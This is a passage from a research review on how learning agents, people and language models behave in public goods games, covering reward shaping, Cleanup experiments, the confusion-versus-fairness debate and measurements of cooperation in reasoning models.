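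Bladon and Galla also placed agents on a small network with one central player. As that player gained neighbours, it defected more, and the outer players stayed out of the game more often. Hubs also cooperated least in Ku and colleagues' study, but Bladon and Galla fixed the multiplier at 1.8, so their central player's temptation to defect grew with the size of its group.

### Learning where to move

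An agent might move to better neighbours instead of leaving the game. Most earlier studies with fixed updating rules found that some movement promotes cooperation, according to *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao separated movement from the decision to contribute by fixing 448 agents as cooperators and 192 as defectors, and letting them learn only where to go.

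The agents occupied a ring of 64 patches. Cooperators produced a resource that everyone consumed and that spread slowly to neighbouring patches. Agents also incurred a crowding cost that rose with the number of others on their patch. Each agent used Q-learning to decide whether to stay, move left or move right, based on the resource and the number of agents on its own patch and the two beside it. The researchers trained the agents for 200 episodes, froze their policies and measured the total payoff of all agents. Cooperators' production costs were always 448.

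| Who learned to move | Benefit from the resource | Crowding cost | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | 2998 | 352 | 2199 |
| Defectors only | 2997 | 344 | 2205 |
| Cooperators only | 3066 | 858 | 1759 |
| Both, at the same learning rate | 3001 | 576 | 1977 |
| Both, cooperators four times as fast | 3014 | 967 | 1599 |

Cooperators that learned to move gathered around resource-rich patches. Their production made those patches richer, which attracted more cooperators. To test this explanation, Zhang and Zhao summarized the learned policies as simple rules and removed the preference for richer neighbouring patches. The clusters disappeared, and the total payoff returned to about its level under random movement.

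Clustering lowered the total because it greatly increased the crowding penalty but hardly changed how much everyone consumed. Cooperators produce the same amount wherever they are. Two patches with ten agents each have a combined crowding penalty of 10, but if all 20 agents share one patch, the penalty is 20. An agent deciding whether to join a crowded patch learns from its own penalty, but not from the penalty it adds for everyone already there.

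The effect of the defectors' learning depended on how the cooperators had trained. When Zhang and Zhao paired trained defectors with cooperators that had trained alongside them, the defectors weakened the clusters. When they paired the same defectors with cooperators that had trained among randomly moving defectors, clustering almost doubled and the total payoff fell from 1759 to 883. Combining separately trained agents may therefore produce an effect that neither population produced during training.

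When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, the clusters often travelled around the ring. Most agents had learned to favour the same direction, although nothing in the environment distinguished left from right. The original policies produced steady travel in 99 of 100 new test runs, compared with only two after the researchers removed the agents' directional preferences. With other amounts of training, travelling clusters could appear, disappear or reverse.

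The loss of welfare persisted with further training. When both types learned at the same rate for up to 1,600 episodes, the total payoff eventually fell to 1,587, below the 1,731 reached when only cooperators learned for that long.

Zhang and Zhao then subtracted from each agent's learning reward the crowding cost that it imposed on others, but still measured welfare with the original payoffs. When only cooperators learned, total welfare rose from 1759 to 2038, recovering about 63% of the loss relative to random movement. When both types learned at the same rate, it rose from 1977 to 2203, and the clusters practically disappeared. Recovery was less complete in a run where cooperators learned 32 times as fast as defectors, with total welfare rising from 781 to only 1617.

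## Changing the rewards to bring about cooperation

Zhang and Zhao's crowding charge raised welfare by making each agent's reward reflect the harm it did to others. An experimenter can likewise change the rewards in the public goods game until an agent earns more by cooperating than by defecting. Agents with memory can sometimes deter defection by withholding their own contributions, but changing the rewards also works on stateless agents, which have no memory.

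### How large the change must be

In the group of five with a multiplier of 3, a player gains 0.4 by defecting. A fine above 0.4 on defectors removes this gain, as does a bonus of the same size for cooperators. Once everyone cooperates, the experimenter no longer has to fine anyone, but a bonus of 0.4 for all five players would still total 2 per round, a fifth of what the group earns. If the experimenter catches only half of all defections, the fine must be above 0.8.

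The experimenter can also add the other players' payoffs to an agent's reward, multiplied by a weight w. Contributing costs the agent 0.4 and gives each of the four others 0.6, so cooperation is better when

0.6 × 4w > 0.4, or w > 1/6.

In any linear game, the weight must exceed (N − r)/[r(N − 1)], which is also the lowest discount factor at which grim trigger can sustain cooperation.

Adding a term for group performance to the reward works similarly. If a fraction v of an agent's reward is the group's average payoff and the rest is its own payoff, v must be above one half for contributing to raise the agent's reward. This is because a contribution raises the group's total payoff by 2, and so its average by 0.4, but lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.4.

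*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes a method called reward exchange, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Contributing then changes an agent's reward by −0.4s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 − s, so agents do better by contributing if they keep less than 60% of their rewards.

| Change to the rewards | Five players, multiplier 3 | Any linear game |
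|---|---|---|
| Fine for defecting or bonus for cooperating | Above 0.4 | Above 1 − r/N |
| Weight on the sum of the others' payoffs | Above 1/6 | Above (N − r)/[r(N − 1)] |
| Fraction of reward from the group average | Above 1/2 | Above (N − r)/(N − 1) |
| Share of its reward that an agent keeps | Below 0.6 | Below r/N |

The players could also pay one another to contribute. A player who pays 0.45 for someone else's contribution gets 0.6 back from the pool, so both gain. A single payer is enough only if r/N is above one half. With a multiplier of 2, a contribution returns 0.4 to each player and the contributor needs at least 0.6 to break even, so two or more players must share the payment. Each would prefer that the others pay, which creates another free-rider problem.

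Agents that explore need larger incentives than those in the table. Boltzmann Q-learners with an inverse temperature of 2 cooperate 50% of the time when a fine of 0.4 exactly cancels the gain from defecting. A fine of 0.8 raises this to 69%, and a fine of about 1.87 raises it to 95%. Fines and bonuses must also grow with the payoffs. If every payoff doubles, a fine of 0.5 no longer deters defection, but a weight of 1/5 on the others' payoffs still does. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) studies this kind of problem among agents that reward one another.

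### Neural-network learners on a lattice

In 2025, Zhaoqilin Yang and colleagues published three studies of agents whose choices come from a neural network. Each study used a 200 × 200 lattice and gave every agent the sum of its payoffs from the five groups it belonged to. With a multiplier of r, an agent gains 1 − r/5 in each group by defecting, or 5 − r in total, so cooperation is dominant once r is above 5.

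The networks learned by policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes an action more likely if it earned more than expected, and limits how far each update can move the probabilities. In the main comparisons with the original rewards, PPO and two related methods produced almost complete defection when the multiplier was below 5 and full cooperation when it was above 5, so the networks learned the dominant action in both cases.

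Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-GCC*, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method first developed to improve the reasoning of language models. It samples eight candidate actions for each agent and compares each action's reward with the average of the eight. The researchers then multiplied every cooperator's payoff by 1 + g(1 − g), where g is the share of cooperators on the whole lattice. The bonus reaches 25% when half the agents cooperate and disappears when all or none do. If cooperators are spread evenly, cooperating is better when

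g(1 − g)[r(1 + 4g) − 5] > 5 − r.

At a multiplier of 3.6, this holds when between 49% and 85% of agents cooperate. In a single run at this multiplier, cooperation levelled off at about 85%, as the formula predicts. Over 50 runs, however, the 95% confidence interval for average cooperation was 5–22%, probably because populations that start with about half their agents cooperating are barely above the 49% tipping point, so many runs fall back to defection. At a multiplier of 4.6, the tipping point is only 17%, and the interval was 95–100%.

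*TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents using PPO and gave a "team utility" about half the weight in each agent's reward, or somewhat more. This utility is a cooperator's own payoff from the group centred on itself, not the team's payoff, and is always zero for a defector. It therefore acts as a bonus for cooperating that grows with the number of cooperating neighbours. With equal weights, cooperating earns the higher reward above a multiplier of 3.75 if half the neighbours cooperate, and above 3 if all do.

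The method also includes a penalty when average team utility falls below 0.5, but the changed reward alone can roughly explain the multipliers at which cooperation appeared. In one run at a multiplier of 3.3, all agents cooperated within 20 iterations. Runs ended with either everyone or nobody cooperating, and the averages over 50 runs imply that only about one in eight runs at 3.3 ended in cooperation. Cooperation became reliable at about 3.6.

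*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of PPO with a critic that sees the whole lattice during training, although each agent still acts on local information. It added 0.75 to an agent's reward for every cooperator in its group, including itself. An agent's choice affects only the 0.75 it earns for itself, so the change amounts to a bonus of that size for cooperating. This bonus exceeds the gain from defecting when the multiplier is above 4.25. All 50 runs ended in defection at a multiplier of 4.3 and in cooperation at 4.4. Without the bonus, the critic made results more consistent between runs but left the boundary between defection and cooperation at 5.

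| Method | Multiplier at which cooperating becomes better | Multiplier at which cooperation appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-GCC | 3.57, if half cooperate | 3.6 in single runs; above half on average from about 4.0 |
| TUC-PPO | 3 to 3.75, depending on the neighbours | 3.3 in one run; reliable from about 3.6 |
| MAPPO-LCR | 4.25 | 4.4 |

In all three studies, the agents learned to cooperate roughly where the new rewards made cooperation the better action, so they learned a different game rather than solving the original dilemma. Yang and colleagues describe their local reward as leaving the original game structure unaltered, which is true of the payoffs but not of the rewards that trained the agents. An experimenter could test whether cooperation depended on the bonus by removing it, continuing to train, and checking whether the agents return to defection.

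In the GRPO-GCC study, Q-learners cooperated about 30% of the time at a multiplier of 3 and never more than 60%, even at a multiplier of 6, where cooperation is the dominant strategy. They responded so weakly to the payoffs that outperforming them is little evidence that a method can solve a dilemma.

### Adaptive rewards and nudging

In *Synergistic effects of adaptive reward and reinforcement learning rules on cooperation*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023) combined Q-learning with rewards that adapt during the game. Cooperation collapsed with Q-learning alone, but adding the adaptive rewards significantly increased it. Cooperation was highest at a particular cost of rewarding, so spending more on rewards did not always help.

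An experimenter can also change the reward of just one agent. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024), in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, put one such agent in a group with three simulated conditional cooperators, which tend to contribute more after others have done so. Each player could contribute any part of one token in each of 25 rounds, and the multiplier was 1.6. The nudging agent learned by PPO, and its reward depended on the other three agents' contributions, not on its own earnings. The reward was either the sum of those contributions or the proportion of them above half a token.

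The researchers ran 10,000 games with each version after training. Compared with groups of four conditional cooperators, total contributions rose by 8.22% with the first reward and 8.85% with the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The nudging agent gave heavily in the first seven rounds and then cut back. The others' contributions began to rise noticeably around round 10.

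The conditional cooperators' learning rule may explain why the increase was small. These agents become more likely to repeat an action if it earns at least 1. An agent that keeps its whole token always earns at least 1, so the nudger's contributions can reinforce free riding as well as giving. The nudger also loses 0.6 for each token it gives, and recovers this only if the others contribute another 1.5 tokens in response. Its training reward does not include this loss.

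### When contributing takes many actions

In the games described so far, an agent contributes by making a single choice. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, an environment in which contributing takes many steps. Five agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in a separate river and slows apple growth, which stops once the river is dirty enough. To contribute, an agent has to go to the river and repeatedly fire a cleaning beam, while others can stay in the orchard and collect apples.

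There is no simple formula for the gain from defecting in this environment. Hughes and colleagues estimated it by training groups with different numbers of free riders. They created free riders by disabling some agents' cleaning beams, and used a small group reward to encourage the rest to clean. Groups did better when everyone cooperated than when nobody did, but a free rider among cooperators earned more than it would by cooperating.

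Ordinary actor-critic agents failed to reach good outcomes. The researchers then subtracted a "guilt" term from each agent's reward, equal to a weight β times its average lead over the others. In the linear game, a defector earns 1 more than each cooperator. If the other four players all cooperate, guilt makes cooperating more rewarding than defecting when β is above 0.4. If nobody else cooperates, the guilt term is zero and defecting still earns 0.4 more than cooperating. Guilt can therefore turn the dilemma into a coordination game.

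The results in Cleanup fit this calculation. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned much more. However, the guilt term helped only if a large proportion of agents had it, and the researchers warned that such agents were easy to exploit. An "envy" term for agents that earned less than others did not help in Cleanup. In the linear game, it discourages cooperation by lowering a cooperator's reward whenever others defect.

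Guilt also gave the agents quicker feedback. An agent that stays in the orchard earns apples immediately, but the harm from a dirty river comes later. The guilt term lowered that agent's reward as soon as it earned more than the others. When Hughes and colleagues delayed this signal, its benefit disappeared.

### Agents that learn to pay others

In the Cleanup experiments above, the researchers chose the extra rewards. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) let agents learn what rewards to give one another. Adding a "give reward" action works poorly, because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often many games later. Yang, Li and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate network for choosing the rewards it gives, and trained that network in four steps.

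1. The agents play a game, and each receives its ordinary rewards plus payments from the others.
2. Each agent updates its policy using this total.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent works out how its payments changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own ordinary rewards. It then adjusts its payments to earn more, after subtracting their cost.

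In a two-agent version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined apple harvest approached that of agents trained centrally to maximize the total. Without the network used to give these rewards, agents learned to clean but then competed for apples.

Agents can also learn to use payments to exploit others. When Yang and colleagues paired a paying agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payer learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Their combined payoff was about −3 per round, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Recipients could not refuse payments, and the researchers left open how to prevent misuse.

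### Recent results in Cleanup

More recent studies show that a group can keep the river clean while sharing the work very unequally. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), four agents trained on their collective reward settled into one mainly cleaning and another monopolizing the apples. Agents trained mainly on individual rewards failed to learn effectively, and so did those with inequity aversion, the method that had worked for Hughes and colleagues.

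Some disagreements may arise because researchers used different versions of Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues did not penalize agents for using the cleaning beam, so agents lost only time by cleaning. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), where language models write programs to control the agents, each use of the beam subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. A reward change large enough to bring about cooperation in one version may therefore be too small in another.

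Cooperation among jointly designed agents can also break down if each agent starts to pursue its own reward. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) studies programs for ten Cleanup agents and attributes their cooperation to joint optimization, not to an equilibrium among self-interested agents.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a version of the game where agents must discover which tools remove which waste. The models adapted by keeping notes over five trials, with no added reward for cooperation. Discovering the rules often improved performance, but fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In a team of five different models, one cooperative agent kept the apples growing but lowered its own return by doing so.

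### Who sets the rewards

These methods assume that somebody can set and enforce the rewards. A fine requires someone to detect defectors and collect the money, and a weight on others' payoffs requires information about what they earned. Hughes and colleagues point out that privacy may rule this out, and that training on a group reward assumes cooperation rather than explaining how it arises among self-interested individuals. Yang and colleagues (2020) add that self-interested parties may refuse to adopt a shared reward.

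A designer of artificial agents often does have this control. A company that trains all the robots in a warehouse can choose their rewards and record what each one earns. If it wants them to cooperate, it has no reason to train them on selfish rewards first. The objection is stronger when the agents have different owners. Each owner then gains by training a selfish agent, so choosing the reward becomes a public goods game among the owners. A platform could solve this by fining every defector, if owners cannot opt out.

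### Scoring by the original payoffs

The experimenter should always score the results by the original payoffs, whatever rewards the agents learn from. Suppose five players can each contribute 1, with a multiplier of 0.8, so every contribution wastes money. If each cooperator receives a bonus of 1, the agents learn to cooperate, because the bonus exceeds the 0.84 they would otherwise gain by defecting. Each agent's training reward rises to 0.8, but under the original payoffs each loses 0.2 per round. A graph of training rewards would therefore show an improvement even though the group had become poorer.

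The program should record original payoffs, fines, bonuses and payments separately for every agent. The experimenter can then report the group's total original payoff, its distribution among the agents, and the cost of the incentives. The distribution matters especially in Cleanup, where the total can be high even when one agent does nearly all the cleaning. If agents pay one another, the experimenter should list their incomes after payments in a separate column, because an agent that spends its time cleaning may collect almost no apples but still receive a good income.

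The forced-defection test should also use both sets of rewards. In the group of five with a fine of 0.5, a stateless agent that switches to defection loses 0.1 under the training rewards but gains 0.4 under the original payoffs.

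## Comparing simulated learners with people and language models

Stateless learners usually begin a public goods game by contributing about half the time, and they contribute less as they gain experience. People behave much the same way, though perhaps for different reasons. Simulated agents start near 50% because the programmer gave them random policies, and their contributions fall because they learn from their own payoffs. Most language models enter the game with a policy they acquired elsewhere.

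### How quickly people stop contributing

*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) combined data from 237 linear public goods games, which had a total of 17,940 participants. Every game lasted at least five rounds and had no punishment, rewards or communication. People contributed an average of 49% of their money in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points per round.

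The decline was faster in some games than in others. To explain the difference, Burton-Chellew and West measured how much of the possible range of a player's payoff is under that player's own control. If m is the per-capita return, a player's own choice can change the payoff by 1 − m, and the other players' choices can change it by m(N − 1). The player's influence is

(1 − m)/[(1 − m) + m(N − 1)].

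With three players and a per-capita return of 0.4, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. With twelve players and the same return, it is 0.6/(0.6 + 4.4), or 12%. Contributions fell faster in games where players had more influence, as expected if people learn by trial and error and notice clear effects more easily.

A player's influence falls as the group grows if the per-capita return is fixed, but it can rise if the multiplier is fixed. With a multiplier of 3, a player's influence is 14% in a group of five and 24% in a group of 30.

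Influence also equals the gain from defecting when rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This gain was 0.14 in the earlier calculation for Cross learners in the group of five. Cross learners with rescaled rewards should therefore reduce their contributions at a speed proportional to influence, at least when their steps are small.

### Playing without knowing that it is a game

The 237 games differed in many ways besides influence, so Burton-Chellew and West also ran an experiment. They gave each of 216 people in Oxford 20 virtual coins per round and let them put any number into a "black box", which returned some coins according to a formula with a chance component. The participants did not know that they were playing a public goods game or that the chance component was the other participants' contributions. Afterwards, at most five described the experiment in terms that one could read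 as social, and most thought it was about risk, gambling or investment.

These people could not have contributed out of generosity or stopped out of resentment. They could only learn from their own payoffs, as an independent learner does.

| Players | Per-capita return | Influence | Correlation between contribution and payoff | Contributions in round 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | −0.73 | 15% |
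| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | −0.41 | Just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | −0.17 | Just over 50% |

In the first game, contributions started at 46%, so they fell by about two points per round, close to the average for ordinary public goods games. In the other two, people on average learned nothing in 16 rounds. The correlations were calculated by assuming that all players' contributions vary independently and by the same amount. They show that two games with nearly equal influence can differ in difficulty, because the contributions of eleven people partly average out. Burton-Chellew and West found that correlations from their own simulations explained the 237 games better than influence did.

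A Cross learner with rescaled rewards would need a step size of about 0.24 to fall from 46% to 15% in 16 rounds. With the same step size and an influence of 12%, it would fall from 46% to about 35%. This calculation ignores chance, which would slow the average decline somewhat at such large steps. The learner ranks the games in the same order as the human results, but people in the harder games learned even less than it would.

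### Confusion or fairness

Burton-Chellew and West argue that people begin the game unsure how to earn the most and gradually learn that contributing costs them money. The rival account is that most people understand the game and are conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute if others do. In this account, they dislike unequal outcomes, so they contribute less after meeting free riders, and cooperation declines.

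The evidence for conditional cooperation comes largely from the strategy method, in which people state in advance how much they would contribute for each average contribution by their groupmates. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025) report in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation* that about half the participants in the original study offered to contribute more when their groupmates did, and many later studies have found the same. Participants receive no payoffs between answers, so trial-and-error learning cannot have produced the pattern.

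The accounts make different predictions about several changes to the game.

| Change to the game | If people are confused learners | If people are fair-minded conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Players have more influence over their own payoffs | Contributions fall faster | They fall at the same speed |
| Contributing is dominant (r above N) | People start in the middle and slowly learn to contribute | People contribute everything from the start |
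| Players see others' contributions but not their own payoffs | Little decline | The usual decline |
| Computers replace the other players | People contribute as before | People contribute nothing |

In the first row, conditional cooperators respond to the difference between their own contributions and those of others. A player who contributes one token more than someone else always earns one token less, whatever the group size or multiplier. If people become more patient when contributions do more good, this account also predicts a slower decline at higher per-capita returns. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this account, and none fitted the 237 games nearly as well as influence. However, the comparison uses group averages from studies up to 2017, so it cannot show that each person behaved like a learner.

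The second row comes from an analysis of ten games in which contributing was the dominant strategy. People's contributions started at 66%, although both selfish and generous players should have contributed everything. Contributions rose faster where players had more influence.

*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports the test in the third row. The 616 participants played nine rounds in groups of four, with a multiplier of 1.6. After each round, some groups saw only their own payoffs, some only their groupmates' contributions, some both, and some neither. Contributions fell 1.7 points per round faster in the payoff-only groups than in those that saw only contributions. Seeing others' contributions had little or no effect on the decline. Anyone who understands the game can calculate their payoff from the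 contributions, so showing it should make no difference to a conditional cooperator.

Researchers disagree most about the test in which people play with computers. Several studies found that people still contributed, and gave more when the computers did. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin had 845 people complete the strategy method with both human and computer groupmates, and 69% cooperated conditionally with the computers. Nobody benefits when a computer earns more, so concern for fairness is a poor explanation for this cooperation.

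### The replies

In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tried to remove confusion by telling some participants which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's income. This had no significant effect on what people were willing to contribute or on their contributions in a repeated game. If many people contribute because they don't know that keeping the money pays more, telling them should have reduced contributions.

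In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly and then compared play with people to play with computers. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with people, which the researchers attribute to social preferences.

Two groups of critics questioned how well the training had worked. On Wang and colleagues' test, at most 4% of participants misunderstood the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of participants in one of the experiments failed an older test, which asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. Wang and colleagues' test fixed the others' total contribution and asked for the best response to it. A person could pass this test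 while wrongly believing that their contribution would influence the others in the same round.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they could not show that the training reduced confusion. Participants still contributed substantially to groups of computers, which Wang and colleagues suggest may be due to social norms. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, they argue that experimenters should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

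The two sides partly measure different things. The amount people contribute with computers is evidence of confusion or habit, and the difference between that and what they contribute with other people is evidence of social motives. Neither quantity shows why contributions decline over rounds. Separating payoffs from social information is a better test of that. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), an older study with limited information, concluded that simple learning could not produce the dynamics usually attributed to conditional cooperators, so the cause of the decline also remains an open question.

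The effect of the per-capita return fits the learning account fairly well. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that people did not contribute more to games played only once when the per-capita return was higher. In repeated games, a higher return slows the decline in contributions. This is what one would expect if the return affects how easily people learn from their payoffs but has little effect on their initial choice.

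Learning from payoffs cannot fully explain how people play. If an experimenter unexpectedly restarts a game after cooperation has declined, people often start contributing again. A stateless Q-learner would not, because announcing a restart does not change its Q-values. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* attributes the recovery to a mixture of self-interest and irrational beliefs about the payoffs. Even if that is right, people act on beliefs that an independent learner does not have.

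### Conditional cooperation from one's own payoffs

Reinforcement learning can look like conditional cooperation. In several experiments, people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many others had cooperated. After defecting, they usually defected again, whatever the others had done. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, reproduced the pattern with agents that saw only their own payoffs. Each agent compared its payoff with a fixed aspiration level, as the agents on Ezaki and Masuda's ring did. In one game, four players could each contribute any amount from 0 to 1, with a multiplier of 1.6 and an aspiration level of 0.9.

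If an agent in this game can give only everything or nothing, contributing earns it 0.4 plus 0.4 times the others' total contribution. This exceeds 0.9 only if the others contribute a total of more than 1.25, or about 42% of their money. The agent therefore becomes more likely to contribute again when the others give more than that, and less likely when they give less. If it keeps its money, it earns at least 1, which always exceeds 0.9, so it becomes more likely to defect whatever the others do. To an observer, the agent would appear to reciprocate after contributing but not after defecting, even though it never saw anyone else's choice.

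Whether the agents match the human pattern depends on their aspiration level. In Ezaki and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, where two defectors earned 1 each and two cooperators earned 3 each, the agents matched it when the aspiration level was between 0 and 1. At 2 the pattern vanished, because defecting was often unsatisfactory and the agents kept switching. At −1 it mostly vanished too, because every outcome was satisfactory. In the public goods game, the agents also needed a rule for which contributions counted as cooperation. The pattern was clear when the cut-off was 30% or 40% of the agent's money and weak when it was 50%.

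In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) built moody conditional cooperation into their agents and let various learning rules adjust its strength. Imitation usually left a single surviving strategy that differed from run to run, and best-response learning led to full defection. Only reinforcement learning led to stable moody cooperation, with about 30% of agents cooperating regardless of the network. However, these agents had aspiration levels between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, the range in which Ezaki and colleagues' agents stopped showing moody cooperation. The two papers support the same general explanation, but their settings are incompatible, so an estimate of people's actual aspiration levels would be valuable.

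Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, applied the explanation to experiments in which people played both kinds of game, and concluded that reinforcement learning accounts for the behaviour. A good fit to people's choices doesn't establish their motives, because a person may learn by reinforcement and also care about fairness. Agents can likewise learn from rewards that include a concern for others. *Social preferences in the public goods game* reports that reinforcement learners with such rewards replicated human behaviour in three settings with different punishment rules.

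A tendency to contribute more after others have done so is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity, in people or in agents. Q-learners that observe the last round can learn conditional strategies, but aspiration learners show a similar pattern without observing anyone. An experimenter can tell the two apart by holding an agent's payoff fixed and changing only what it observes about the others, since an aspiration learner will not react to that change.

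### Language models in a single round

A language model in a public goods game usually receives a prompt containing the rules and perhaps a history of play, then outputs its choice. The payoffs do not change the model's parameters, so any change in its behaviour between rounds comes from changes to the text in the prompt. The prompt may also not specify a goal for the model, whereas a Q-learner's reward defines its goal.

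In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) described a one-round game to eight models, 100 times each. Four players each had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them to a pool that was doubled and split equally, so a player earned 50 points more by defecting than by contributing. The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

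| Developer | Ordinary model | Cooperation | Reasoning model | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison is still useful for studying how reasoning affects cooperation.

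Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 agents play in groups for ten rounds without telling them the number of rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. If these figures are the group's total profit, the maximum would be 4,000, since full cooperation earns each player an extra 100 points per round. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more, until the two behaved similarly. Groups with two of each began at 57.5% cooperation and ended below 50%.

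### Rewards and punishments among language models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier was 1.6. Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups with separate pools. In one group, members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away.

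If all seven agents join this group, the per-capita return is 0.23, and an agent earns about 15.4 tokens more by contributing nothing than by contributing all 20. If the other six members each spent one token to punish it, the agent would lose 18 tokens, which is enough to deter it. Deterring it with rewards for contributors would take 16 tokens.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Choices of the group with sanctions |
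|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The last five rows are reasoning models. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 tokens, and by the end 93% of them had chosen the group with sanctions. Llama matched them but relied more on rewards. People punished 1.66 times for every reward, while every language model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. The models' cooperation may therefore be easier for a determined free rider to undermine, although the experiment did not include one.

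Most results are averages over five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each, so their positions in the table could easily change.

### Whether reasoning causes the free riding

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 cannot show whether reasoning reduces cooperation, because the two models also differ in their training. Li and Shirado therefore tested GPT-4o with and without reasoning. When they required it to write out intermediate steps, cooperation fell sharply at five or six steps and was 33% at 15 steps, compared with 96% without them. In a separate test, asking it to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%.

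The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the added steps must have caused the change, but they may have done so through their content. In one example, GPT-4o's plan ended with a step for considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest, although the prompt had not asked it to be selfish. A request to reconsider may also suggest that the first answer was wrong. A useful control would be to ask the model for equally long reasoning about what is best for the group. If cooperation stayed at 96%, the content of the reasoning would matter more than its length.

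Other results are evidence against a general rule that more reasoning reduces cooperation. Extended thinking reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation by only six points. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort, though its contributions became more erratic.

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which cooperation changes. They compared three versions of small open models (up to 8 billion parameters) from seven families: the base model, trained only to predict text; a version fine-tuned on example responses; and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to the last 40 rounds. Every copy had to give a reason before choosing.

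| Per-capita return | Base model | Fine-tuned on examples | Further trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 35% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 57% | 34% | 31% |

Almost all the decline in cooperation happened during training on examples, before the stage that uses rewards. Cooperation can therefore fall without reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The base models' high figures should be read with caution because they hardly vary with the per-capita return and are not far from the 50% expected from random choice. These models may have responded less to the payoffs, whereas the trained versions did cooperate less when cooperating cost more.

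The evidence supports the claim that making GPT-4o deliberate reduced its cooperation in a one-round game, but it does not establish that reasoning training generally makes a model a free rider.

### What the model reads about past and future rounds

Liu and colleagues found that trained models cooperated less when they saw more past rounds. Across six games, including the public goods game, showing 40 rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by an average of 8 points in the models fine-tuned on examples and 11 points after further training. Cooperation fell by about 1 point in the base models. A longer record contains more defections to respond to, and if the agents are slow to resume cooperating, each response adds another defection to the record.

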